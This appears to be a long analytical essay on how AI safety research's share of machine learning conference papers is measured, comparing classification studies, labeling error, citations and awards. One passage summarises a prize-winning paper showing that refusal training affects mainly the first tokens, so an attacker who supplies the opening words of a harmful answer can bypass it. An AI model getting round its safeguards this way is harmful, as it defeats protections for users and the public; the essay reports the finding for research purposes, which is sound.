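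They also give examples of how the wording changed. "Mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, became a prominent term only recently, but related methods had existed since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". Early papers on training software agents presented the work as a technical problem of learning from rewards, while later ones openly described it as a way to align machines with human goals.

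If safety is an ordinary part of engineering, we would expect its share of papers to stay roughly steady, because each new kind of system needs some people to make it dependable. As language models replaced image classifiers at the center of the field, the same sort of researcher would have moved from classifiers to language models, and a narrow count would have included only the later work.

This argument has limits. A method for tricking an image classifier may resemble one for getting a chatbot to help with a weapon, but the possible harm is very different, and so is the knowledge needed to prevent it. The review also contains little of the work at the center of the narrow definition. Of its eight types of risk, the least common was undesirable behavior, which includes agents that modify themselves, agents that resist correction, and AI as a threat to human existence. Peer-reviewed work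 on those dangers was scarce in 2023, as the narrow counts indicate.

The Stanford figures allow a rough test of the claim that the mix changed. Between 2023 and 2025, transparency and explainability fell from 4.6 to 2.5 percent of accepted papers at the six conferences, and privacy fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent, a combined loss of about three percentage points. Over the same two years, safety gained nearly five points in Silva's narrow count. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, and there is no evidence that the lost work moved to safety. But even if all of it did, about two points of the rise would remain unexplained.

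## Why the counts disagree

In the narrow counts, safety's share of conference papers has risen many times over since 2020, while in Stanford's broad count it has stayed roughly level. The results differ mainly because the counts mostly cover different papers. Labeling errors and the small number of papers in the early years also matter, but they affect the size of the rise more than whether there was one.

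### The same papers under two definitions

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept 6,442 that were mainly about one field or the other. They define safety broadly, as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended.

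Silva compared the two studies' labels by matching papers on title, conference and year. Roytburg and Miller's study included 5,446 papers from conferences that Silva also covered, and Silva matched 4,317 of them. The table shows how Silva's lenient first pass classified the matched papers.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Matched papers | Silva: safety | Silva: ethics | Silva: reliability | Silva: general machine learning |
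|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The studies agree on about four in five ethics papers but only about one in four safety papers. Roughly 510 of the 1,882 papers are safety papers under the narrow definition, and Silva's stricter second pass would have removed some of those. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broad definition add the reliability class to safety. That would raise the match to 58 percent, but Silva's model classified nearly a third of the papers as ordinary machine learning.

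Four kinds of paper show where the lines fall. The Stanford column is what its keyword list implies.

| Kind of paper | Silva | Roytburg and Miller | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image classifier resist slightly altered pictures | Reliability | Safety | Security and safety, if the abstract mentions attacks |
| Getting a chatbot to break its own rules (a jailbreak) | Safety | Safety | Security and safety |
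| Working out how a tiny "toy" network reaches its answers | Safety, if the lesson is general | Safety or explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Teaching a system by trial and error while avoiding risky actions (safe reinforcement learning) | Often general machine learning | Safety | Security and safety, if the abstract mentions safety |

Some of the most surprising disagreements come from how the counts treat safe reinforcement learning. Silva found that many papers in the general class use safety vocabulary in another sense, and gives the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system stays close to actions it already has evidence about. The aim may be to stop a robot from breaking things, or only to get better results from limited data.

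Both definitions draw on published research agendas. Roytburg and Miller trace theirs to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five technical problems, including safe exploration and coping with conditions unlike those in training. The narrow definition now excludes much of the work on these two problems. Silva adapted the list of safety topics from agendas published in 2025. That list will fit papers from 2025 better than papers from 2020, which makes growth look steeper. It is still the right list for finding out when today's version of safety research took hold.

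Some readers would find even the narrow definition too broad. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72 percent of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 deal with control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts 101 of the Tracker's 2,328 papers in the same four topics. If safety research means only work on these four topics, it was still a tiny part of these conferences after the jump.

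### What keyword searches miss

Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety than Silva, yet their collection seems to lack most of Silva's safety papers. Silva's lenient pass found 3,172 safety papers, but by the percentages in the first table, only about 680 of them were among the matched papers. Part of the gap arises because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and about a fifth of their papers had no match. Those reasons probably explain less than half of it.

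The keyword filter is the likely cause. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields, and excluded any paper that matched none of them. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the remaining 11,831 papers by whether safety or ethics was the main topic. This second step could remove irrelevant papers, but it could not recover relevant ones that the keywords had missed.

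Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers. The safety terms matched 91 percent of the safety papers but also 41 percent of the unrelated ones, so they added the language model. The 91 percent is probably an overestimate, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. Papers too recent for those surveys, written in newer language, would have been a harder test.

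The three conferences publish much the same kind of work, but the keywords matched 12.8 percent of papers at NeurIPS, 5.8 percent at ICLR and 5.6 percent at ICML. The language model then kept 98 percent of the ICLR matches but only 53 percent of the NeurIPS matches. Either the searches did not run the same way on each conference's records, or the keywords missed many safety papers at ICLR and ICML.

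Something similar may have flattened the responsible-AI series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Alignment training is a more likely cause than new words for attacks, since "alignment" is not on the report's keyword list. Papers on alignment training make up 398 of Silva's papers, or 18 percent. New words for attacks are unlikely to be the problem because the list includes "red teaming", and an abstract about jailbreaks will nearly always mention attacks or safety, which are also on the list.

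It is possible to put a ceiling on the damage. Suppose that Stanford's search missed every one of Silva's safety papers, in every year. Adding them all back would give:

2020: (489 + 34) ÷ 5,417 = 9.7%

2025: (1,521 + 1,282) ÷ 15,945 = 17.6%

The denominators are Silva's totals for Stanford's six conferences. Even on this extreme assumption, the broad share less than doubles in five years, while Silva's narrow share rises thirteenfold. The real figure must be well below the ceiling, because Stanford's keywords certainly caught many of these papers, and some of the others appeared at language conferences that Stanford does not cover. Missing keywords may therefore make the broad series somewhat too flat, but they cannot explain the whole gap between the two series, which comes mainly from the difference in definition.

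### Labeling errors and small numbers

Any method of labeling makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some safety papers, and it lets in some papers on other subjects. Sensitivity is the fraction of true safety papers that it finds, and specificity is the fraction of other papers that it correctly leaves out. Together they determine the share that a study reports:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

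When safety papers are rare, false positives can make up most of the count. The three conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019. If a model wrongly labeled 0.3 percent of them as safety, it would report about 8 safety papers even if there were none. The Tracker found 9 that year. In 2026 it found 999, and the same error rate would produce only about 33 false positives.

The Tracker has no published error rate, so the table below uses some possible ones. The last row assumes that the model recognized fewer of the older papers, perhaps because those papers used different words.

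| Assumed errors | Rise in true share, 2019 to 2026 | Rise in true share, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Finds 90% of safety papers, wrongly includes 0.1% of others | 35-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Finds 90% of safety papers, wrongly includes 0.3% of others | about 240-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Finds 50% in the earlier year and 90% in the later, wrongly includes none | 14-fold | 1.5-fold |

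Wrongly included papers inflate the early counts, which makes growth look smaller than it was. The counts overstate growth only if the model found a larger share of the safety papers in later years. To account for the whole jump between 2023 and 2024, it would need to have found 90 percent of safety papers in 2024 and only a third in 2023. That is very unlikely with the same model, the same instructions and papers written a year apart. It is much more plausible that vocabulary changed enough over seven years to make the early papers harder to find, which is another reason to distrust the 25-fold figure.

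Chance adds its own uncertainty. The Tracker covers every accepted paper, so it has no sampling error in the usual sense, but luck helps decide which papers reviewers accept and in which year a team finishes its work. A standard way to allow for this is to treat each year's count as one draw from a random process. For a ratio of two small shares, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the counts:

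standard error of the logarithm ≈ √(1/9 + 1/999) ≈ 0.33

The 95 percent range for the 25-fold rise is about 13-fold to 48-fold, before allowing for labeling mistakes. The same calculation for 2023 and 2024, which starts from 101 papers instead of nine, gives a range of 2.2-fold to 3.4-fold.

Silva's checks give some idea of how reliable this kind of labeling is. The scores of 0.89 for the lenient pass and 0.46 for the stricter one use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

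kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two models agreed 98 percent of the time in the lenient pass and 85 percent in the stricter one. Chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement in the stricter pass, so its kappa, which corrects for chance, is moderate on the usual scale, where a value above 0.80 is almost perfect. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when most papers get the same label, was 0.79 for the stricter pass.

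Those figures also imply that the second model was more lenient and would have passed about nine in ten candidates, compared with Silva's 77 percent. One of Silva's two authors reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the stricter label in 29. If the lenient model were right, the rise would be less steep.

At 98 percent agreement, the models would still disagree on about 139 of the 6,946 papers from 2020, four times the 34 safety papers in Silva's final count for that year. Many of the disputed papers were probably about ethics, and all 18 mistakes the human reader found in the lenient pass were papers it should have dropped. The stricter pass could remove papers of that kind. But the formula needs sensitivity and specificity, which can't be calculated from agreement between models. To measure them, someone would have to read a random sample of papers from each year, including papers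 that the model rejected.

Roytburg and Miller also checked their language model against two human readers on 120 papers. The model agreed with one reader on 109 papers and with the other on 113. The two readers agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between the readers, but 111 out of 120 is also 0.925, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, without kappa's correction for chance.

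### Motive, content or employer

These disagreements about definition are older than the language-model counts. In 2020 Jess Riedel and a collaborator compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) to help donors compare safety organizations. They included a paper only if it told other researchers something substantial about the problem and was directly motivated by concern about transformative AI. They excluded papers that somebody would probably have written without that concern.

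Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that the list favored certain employers. It included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more robust, but left out another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. Steinhardt argued that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and that doctoral students without such co-authors would lose recognition for similar work.

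Riedel replied that the tilt was towards safety organizations, not large ones, and that it arose because the compilers had asked organizations for lists of their papers and looked through review articles. Finding unaffiliated researchers one by one took too long. Riedel also thought that the Hendrycks papers were borderline, since they might well have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. By that standard, Riedel would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too.

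Steinhardt's best example was verification, which means proving mathematically that a network will behave within set limits. Steinhardt expected that if a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, had worked on verification and made little progress, its papers would have made the list, while the academic papers that opened up the subject might not. Compilers who select papers by motive have to guess at it, and the easiest clue is a researcher's employer, so they could easily end up selecting by affiliation instead. Riedel agreed that the list should be consistent, and said that the hypothetical institute papers should be left out too. Riedel was open to including early work that had led to important results, but as a layman could not tell which papers those were.

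Content is the best of the three tests for measuring growth. Motives are hard to read from a paper, and some authors hide them. Riedel did not require papers to mention transformative AI, so as to include researchers at institutions where the subject seemed too strange. Employers are easy to identify, but if papers were counted because a safety organization had backed them, safety organizations would appear to have caused nearly all of the growth, even if they had not. The language-model counts are based on content as the abstract presents it, with affiliations looked up separately.

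The database also shows how much the choice can matter over a single year:

| Technical safety work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organizations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organizations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |
| Safety papers at the three conferences, from the Tracker | 9 | 26 | +189% |

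The compilers did not know why the number of formal papers dropped. They suspected that many papers from 2020 were still missing because organizations had not yet reported them and review articles had not yet cited them. The pandemic may also have contributed, although the number of papers on governance and strategy did not fall. Lists that depend on organizations and reviews will usually undercount the latest year, a problem that counts from conference proceedings avoid.

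### Old work under a new label

Even an accurate classifier can mislead if authors change how they describe their work. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the related concern that safety benchmarks may not measure progress on safety at all, so general improvements in AI could pass for safety gains. Silva cites the study as a reason to exclude general reliability work from the safety class. The concern could apply to most of the field, since 94 percent of the papers Silva classified as safety rely on automated metrics.

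Some of the growth in paper counts may come from authors adding a line about safety once the subject became fashionable. Silva's scores for how central safety is to each paper partly test this. If authors were just adding a line, side mentions should have made up a growing share of the candidate papers. That share seems to have shrunk, since only about a quarter of the candidates from 2020 passed the stricter of Silva's two passes, compared with about four-fifths of those from 2025.

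This is decent evidence that the counted papers do more than mention safety in passing, but weak evidence that they weren't rewritten throughout as safety papers. The same robustness method would get the top score if its author presented it as a safety method from the first sentence. Still, 37 percent of Silva's safety papers name no harm in their abstracts, so the model must have classified those by their subject rather than by talk of danger.

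The mix of topics offers another test. If authors had only relabeled existing work, the topics should have stayed roughly the same while the numbers grew. Instead, they changed a great deal:

| Group of topics | Share of Silva's safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Attacking, defending, testing or constraining models | 18% | 60% |
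| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 17.6% | 0.6% |

The early percentages are rough because the 2020 count includes only 34 papers. But research on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chat models, and much of it would not have applied to the systems of 2020.

Relabeling is hardest to rule out in the group that went from 18 to 60 percent, because Silva counts attacks on language models as safety and attacks on image classifiers as reliability. Without that group, safety's share of all papers still rises about sixfold, from 0.4 percent in 2020 (about 28 papers) to 2.5 percent in 2025 (about 510). Silva's distinction between language models and image classifiers could therefore account for much of the thirteenfold rise, but not all of it.

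The rest is mostly interpretability, where some researchers may have moved from the older field of explainable AI and changed their vocabulary. A direct test would be to remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from every abstract, rerun the classifier, and see how much of the jump remains. Another test, which also needs only titles and abstracts, would be to count all papers on attacks against AI systems together, regardless of the type of system.

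### Work outside the main track

All of these counts leave out a large part of safety research. Silva excludes workshops, datasets tracks, demonstrations, student papers and Findings, a secondary outlet for papers at the language conferences. Roytburg and Miller include Findings and any workshop papers in the official proceedings. They leave out preprints because these have not been peer reviewed, many later become conference papers, and there is no practical way to search all of them for safety work without skewing the sample.

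Safety researchers depend on informal outlets more than most researchers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and that the latest work often appears as preprints or blog posts. To compare safety with ethics, they began with the 383 papers from their earlier literature review and added 1,397 more, mainly from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, up to July 2025, so nearly four-fifths of their safety collection came from outside the database search. They still left out blog posts, which usually lack the records such a study needs, and they acknowledge that starting from known laboratories could bias the selection. Steinhardt made a similar complaint in 2020.

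The omissions could make growth look faster or slower than it was. If researchers who used to write blog posts began submitting to conferences, the main-track counts would rise faster than the amount of research did. But a company that tests its model for dangerous capabilities may publish the results only in a report. Silva found just 11 papers on such tests in six years, which surely understates how many researchers were working on them.

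Main-track paper counts are therefore a poor measure of how much safety research exists, but a reasonable measure of how far it has entered mainstream machine learning. The Tracker recommends reading its figures the second way.

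## Subject areas, awards and citations as signs of recognition

Paper counts show how much safety research the conferences accept, but they leave open when safety became a recognized area. No particular number of papers marks that point. By the Tracker's count, safety's share reached about 1 percent in 2022 and 4 percent in 2024, and someone with only those figures could defend either year. Recognition depends on how other researchers treat a topic, which suggests four tests:

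- Have the organizers given safety a subject area of its own?
- Do safety papers win prizes and the limited slots for talks?
- Do researchers in other areas cite safety papers?
- Do the same people keep publishing on safety?

### When the organizers made room for safety

In 2019 and 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to choose one primary subject area for each paper from a list and allowed several secondary ones. The program chairs used these choices to find suitable reviewers. A new area on the list therefore suggests that the chairs expected papers on the topic and wanted reviewers who could judge them.

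The NeurIPS list of subject areas for 2019 had no area for safety. The nearest were "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" and "Privacy, Anonymity, and Security", both under "Applications", and "Adversarial Learning", under "Algorithms". In 2020 NeurIPS moved fairness and privacy to a new heading, "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", and added "AI Safety" under the same heading. AI Safety was one of about 160 areas on the full list, with the same standing as music modeling or brain imaging.

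The Tracker found only 26 safety papers across the three conferences that year, and ChatGPT was still more than two years away. The organizers can't have been responding to many safety papers in the narrow sense, although researchers had already been holding safety workshops at the conferences. The list doesn't define "AI Safety", so an author with a paper on robust image classifiers could have chosen it too.

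The wording then changed several times. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2021 listed AI safety first among four examples of social aspects, before fairness, privacy and interpretability. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* for 2023, the heading had become "Social and economic aspects of machine learning", and "safety" was one of six examples. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has 21 topics, none of which is safety or alignment. The closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI".

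The 2026 call also dropped fairness, privacy and interpretability, so the organizers did not single safety out. The wording alone is a poor guide to recognition, since safety's share of papers at the other two conferences was the highest yet that year. The calls are short and list topics only as examples, so a missing topic means little, though a new one is decent evidence that organizers had noticed it.

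ICLR's public description of its subject has been steadier and shows no effect of the jump in safety papers. *The Eleventh International Conference on Learning Representations*, the page for ICLR's 2023 meeting, already lists safety among "societal considerations", next to fairness and privacy. The 2024 call for papers has the phrase "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and the organizers kept it word for word in the *Call for Papers* for 2025, the *Call for Papers* for 2026 and the 2027 call.

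"Alignment" took longer to appear. It is in none of those four ICLR calls, but the form that authors filled in for ICLR 2026 had an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Alignment was therefore part of a named area by autumn 2025 at the latest.

By 2026, ICML had a subject area for safety, one of several under social aspects. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists the primary area of each paper ICML accepted that year, with 84 areas in all.

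### What authors file under safety

In the ICML dataset, these areas fit any definition of safety only loosely. One paper in the safety area, which a narrow count would probably leave out, describes a better detector for AI-generated images. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* is about training language models to follow conflicting human preferences. It lists "AI Safety" as a keyword, and ICML made it a spotlight paper, a mark of distinction. But its subject area is large language models, so a count of the safety area would miss it.

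For ICLR 2026 there is a count of submissions by primary area. A forum user called root, in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, sorted 19,658 papers soon after the deadline. These are some of the areas:

| Rank | Primary area | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundation or frontier models, including language models | 3,962 | 20.2% |
| 2 | Applications to vision, audio and mixed media | 3,458 | 17.6% |
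| 3 | Generative models | 1,841 | 9.4% |
| 4 | Alignment, fairness and safety | 1,512 | 7.7% |
| 5 | Datasets and benchmarks | 1,496 | 7.6% |
| 6 | Reinforcement learning | 1,291 | 6.6% |
| 9 | Explainable AI | 689 | 3.5% |

An anonymous forum post is a weak source, but its total is close to the official one. ICLR accepted 27.4 percent of all valid submissions. At that rate, about 415 papers in the alignment, fairness and safety area would have been accepted.

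The ICLR area's 7.7 percent share and the Tracker's 8.3 percent for ICLR and ICML in 2026 are close, though they measure different things. The ICLR area includes fairness and privacy, which the Tracker classifies elsewhere, but leaves out safety papers whose authors chose another area, such as explainable AI or foundation models. These differences have opposite effects on the share, so they may cancel out.

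The count shows that this was a large area by the field's standards. More authors chose it than chose reinforcement learning, a long-established branch of machine learning. A single year's count can't show when that became true, but someone could repeat it for earlier years using ICLR's public record of submissions.

### Prizes and talks

ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) lists three outstanding papers out of 3,704 accepted. One of them, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, is a safety paper under either definition.

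Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argue that this training can change mainly the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer. A model that starts with a refusal goes on refusing, but if an attacker gets it past the opening, for example by supplying the first words of a harmful answer, it may well continue. This weakness also helps explain why further training, even on harmless material, can undo the safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that extending the safety training further into the answer gave better protection against some common attacks. They also designed a way to retrain a model that limits how much those first tokens change.

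The other two winners were also about language models. One was on how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model's answers, and the other was on correcting facts a model has stored. The safety paper's award could therefore be partly due to the general popularity of language models.

One prize is also too few to show that safety had special standing. By the Tracker's count, safety made up 6.1 percent of accepted papers at the three conferences in 2025. If ICLR had drawn its three winners by lot from papers with that mix, the chance of at least one safety paper would have been:

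1 − (1 − 0.061)³ ≈ 17%

Including the three honorable mentions, none of which was mainly about safety, raises the chance to 31 percent. The award shows that a safety paper could win the conference's highest honor, but it doesn't show that safety papers did better than others.

Prizes also reflect the judgment of very few people. At ICLR, a committee of nine chose the winners in two stages. The number of awards is not growing with the conference. In 2026, ICLR accepted over 5,000 papers but named only two outstanding papers and one honorable mention.

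Under a broad definition, a safety paper won a top prize much earlier. NeurIPS (2021) gave one of its six outstanding paper awards to *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, a theoretical paper that the narrow definition would normally exclude.

Talks would make a better test because there are more of them. ICLR gave 213 papers an oral presentation in 2025, or about 6 percent of those it accepted. These included safety papers, such as one on protecting a model against harmful fine-tuning, which one researcher's *ICLR 2025 oral notes* list under "Safety". If safety's share of the talks matched its share of accepted papers at the three conferences, there would have been about 13 safety talks. A total of 25 would suggest that reviewers rated safety work unusually highly, and four would suggest the opposite. Classifying the 213 abstracts would be a small job, and repeating it for each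 year since 2020 would show whether safety papers had to wait for this kind of recognition.

### What average citations can show

ETO found that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had received 28 citations, about 75 percent more than the average AI article, which had received 16. This seems to be good evidence of recognition, though there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Older articles have had longer to collect citations. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over the period, so many were new when ETO counted their citations. If AI research in general grew more slowly, the average safety article was younger than the average AI article, and the comparison understates safety's lead. ETO's newer data by country, for 2019 to 2024, show how much age could matter. Safety research in India grew by 1,481 percent and averaged 13 citations per article, while safety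 research in the United States grew by 66 percent and averaged 48, though other differences between the countries must also play a part.

ETO compares safety research with all AI research, most of which was published in venues less prominent than NeurIPS. Papers at leading conferences get more attention whatever their topic. If safety researchers publish at these conferences more often than the average AI researcher, that alone will raise their citation counts.

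ETO counts research on explainability and on resistance to hostile inputs as safety research. This research produces tools that people use in other work. For example, a medical team that uses a standard method to explain a model's predictions will cite the paper that introduced the method. Such citations are weak evidence about whether anyone outside safety reads papers on scheming or scalable oversight.

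**A few famous papers.** An average can be high because of a small number of articles. ETO's newer figures allow a rough check for the United States. Researchers there contributed to 11,829 safety articles, with an average of 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 were among the most cited tenth of safety articles worldwide for their year, and they averaged 235.3. Multiplying these out gives:

(1,643 × 235.3) ÷ (11,829 × 48.1) ≈ 68%

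About 14 percent of the articles received 68 percent of the citations. The other 10,186 articles averaged about 18 citations each. Citations are probably concentrated in AI research generally too, so this doesn't overturn ETO's comparison, but a few widely used methods could account for much of the gap between 28 and 16.

It would be fairer to compare each safety paper with other papers from the same conference and year, and count how often the safety paper had more citations. This would control for age and venue, and would keep a few famous papers from dominating the result.

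### Citations from outside the field

Even a fair comparison would leave out who is doing the citing. A small group of researchers who all cite one another can have high averages while everyone else ignores them. The more telling measure is the share of citations that come from outside:

outside-citation share = citations from papers on other subjects ÷ all citations received

Researchers could test whether safety has become part of machine learning by calculating the outside share of citations to each year's safety papers at the three conferences. This is the percentage of citations that come from papers the study does not class as safety. If a safety paper has 100 citations and 70 come from such papers, its outside share is 70 percent. The Tracker lists citation networks as future work, and its published labels would be a natural starting point.

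The measure has a trap, however. The outside share tends to fall as a field grows, even if nobody's habits change. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers, 20 of them on safety. Each safety paper cites ten earlier safety papers, and one in ten of the other papers cites one. Later, with the same total and the same habits, 60 papers are on safety:

| | 20 safety papers | 60 safety papers |
|---|---|---|
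| Citations from safety papers | 200 | 600 |
| Citations from other papers | 98 | 94 |
| Outside share | 33% | 14% |

In this example, safety appears to have become more closed, even though outsiders are as interested as before. A study would also need to report how often other papers cite safety work, which here stays at one in ten. If that figure rose from 2020 to 2025, it would be strong evidence of recognition, because having more safety researchers who cite one another would not be enough to raise it.

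Counts of citations from outside the field also depend on how safety research is defined. A robustness researcher who cites an alignment paper is an outsider under a narrow definition but not under a broad one. A citation can also be a criticism, or a courtesy in an opening paragraph. The measure can still be useful, but the definition should stay the same from year to year, and it would help to read a sample of the citing sentences.

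### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They considered citations a noisy sign of whether one researcher had taken up another's ideas, and thought writing a paper together showed fuller engagement. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They then labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

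| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. That share was 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher.

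The researchers compared the real network with two kinds of random network, called null models, and generated 1,000 of each. The first kind kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of collaborators but randomly changed who worked with whom. The real network was more divided than chance would explain under both models.

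The 83.1 percent needs some care. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. But by their definitions, a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. Two such people can't have written a paper together, so a network of pure authors would have no links between the fields at all. The percentages also fit together exactly if everyone in the network belongs to one of two groups. For every 100 links within safety, the figures for the two fields imply about 36 links between the fields and 77 within ethics:

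(100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller must therefore have placed the mixed authors, who are half of the total, on the side each leaned towards, or used a similar rule. The network shows that people who lean the same way tend to work together, which is a weaker finding than a split between two groups of specialists.

Some of the division also comes from how the labels work. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper pushes both of them towards the same label. Imagine that every author has two papers, that each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and that a coin toss settles ties. An author then has a 75 percent chance of getting the label of any one of their papers. Two people who share one paper will have the same label this often:

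0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

With random labels, the figure would be 50 percent. Neither null model allows for this, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers the author shares. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. The real figure is well above 62.5 percent, so some division would probably remain, but less than the published comparison suggests.

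Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the fields of safety and ethics depend on a few people to connect them. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking researchers in the two fields and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors.

| Shortest chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborators changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
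| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

They conclude that the connection is fragile. But prolific authors hold most co-authorship networks together, and the differences from the shuffled network are statistically significant but small, so most of this dependence on prolific authors would exist even if the labels were assigned at random. The distances are more persuasive evidence of a gap. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, against 21.5 percent in the shuffled network.

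A second network, which links papers that share authors, looks less divided. In this network, 71.2 percent of links stay within a field, but only 46.5 percent of links from safety papers do. More than half of the links from safety papers therefore lead to ethics papers, which is evidence against a closed safety community.

The network also compares safety only with ethics, because Roytburg and Miller removed about 96,000 papers on other subjects before drawing it. Someone with two safety papers and 40 on optimization would look the same as someone who worked only on safety. The network therefore can't show whether safety researchers were separate from the rest of machine learning, which is the comparison that matters most for recognition. It also can't show who cited whom. As Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, two groups might never write together and still read and cite each other constantly.

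### Whether the same people stay

The author counts help show whether safety has a stable body of researchers. Only 22 percent of all authors in the set had two or more papers in it. Among authors with only safety papers, 13 percent did, or 1,233 people. This undercounts committed safety researchers, because a single ethics keyword in one paper was enough to class an author as mixed instead of safety-only. Adding all the mixed authors with at least two papers gives an upper limit of 3,561.

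These numbers don't show that researchers leave safety. In a fast-growing field, many authors are too new to have published again. Students who take jobs in industry may stop publishing but keep working on the subject. Without a similar figure for another field, such as reinforcement learning, it's impossible to tell whether 22 percent is low. The set is also based on a broad definition of safety, so many of these people worked on robustness.

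To date the arrival of a stable safety community, someone would have to follow each year's new safety authors and see what share published on safety again within two or three years. If that share was already high for those who started in 2020, a small but committed community existed before the surge in papers. If it rose only for those who started in 2023, the community formed along with the surge.

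### Comparing the dates

Of these signs of recognition, only subject areas and prizes have dates, which span five years. NeurIPS created its safety area in 2020, and ICLR listed safety by 2023. A robustness paper won a NeurIPS prize in 2021, and a paper on the safety training of language models won one at ICLR in 2025. The number of narrow safety papers jumped in 2024, between the two events that best fit the narrow definition.

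That order is to be expected even if attitudes had changed little. Adding one more area to a list of 160 takes the organizers almost no effort, but a prize committee can choose only from the accepted papers. In 2021 about 0.7 percent of accepted papers were on safety in the narrow sense. If the six prizes at NeurIPS had been drawn at random, the chance of a safety paper winning one would have been about 4 percent. The lack of an early prize is therefore not evidence that committees looked down on the subject.

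The 2020 subject area suggests that recognition began before 2023. Organizers accepted safety as a legitimate topic when hardly anyone was submitting papers on it. But listing a topic on a form is a modest kind of recognition, and it took about four more years for large numbers of authors to submit safety papers.

The same lists give some support to the view that safety research was always present, but only if safety is defined broadly. "Adversarial Learning" and "Uncertainty Estimation" were already subject areas under "Algorithms" in 2019, so researchers could submit robustness work there without calling it safety. NeurIPS added safety by name in 2020, under a heading about machine learning's effects on society.

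## The view that deliberate field-building produced the growth

When NeurIPS made AI safety a subject area in 2020, few researchers were submitting papers on it. People who credit field-building say that funders and organizers had already spent years preparing the field. By the time ChatGPT appeared, there were published lists of problems to work on, academics who could supervise students, and organizations that could pay them. On this view, language models attracted many researchers to AI safety, but most of the newcomers would have worked on something else if the field hadn't already existed.

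Open Philanthropy, for years the field's main private funder, makes this case about its own work. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it wrote that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The argument starts from the premise that companies will spend too little on safety unless somebody else pays for it, because making models more capable brings quick profits, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people.

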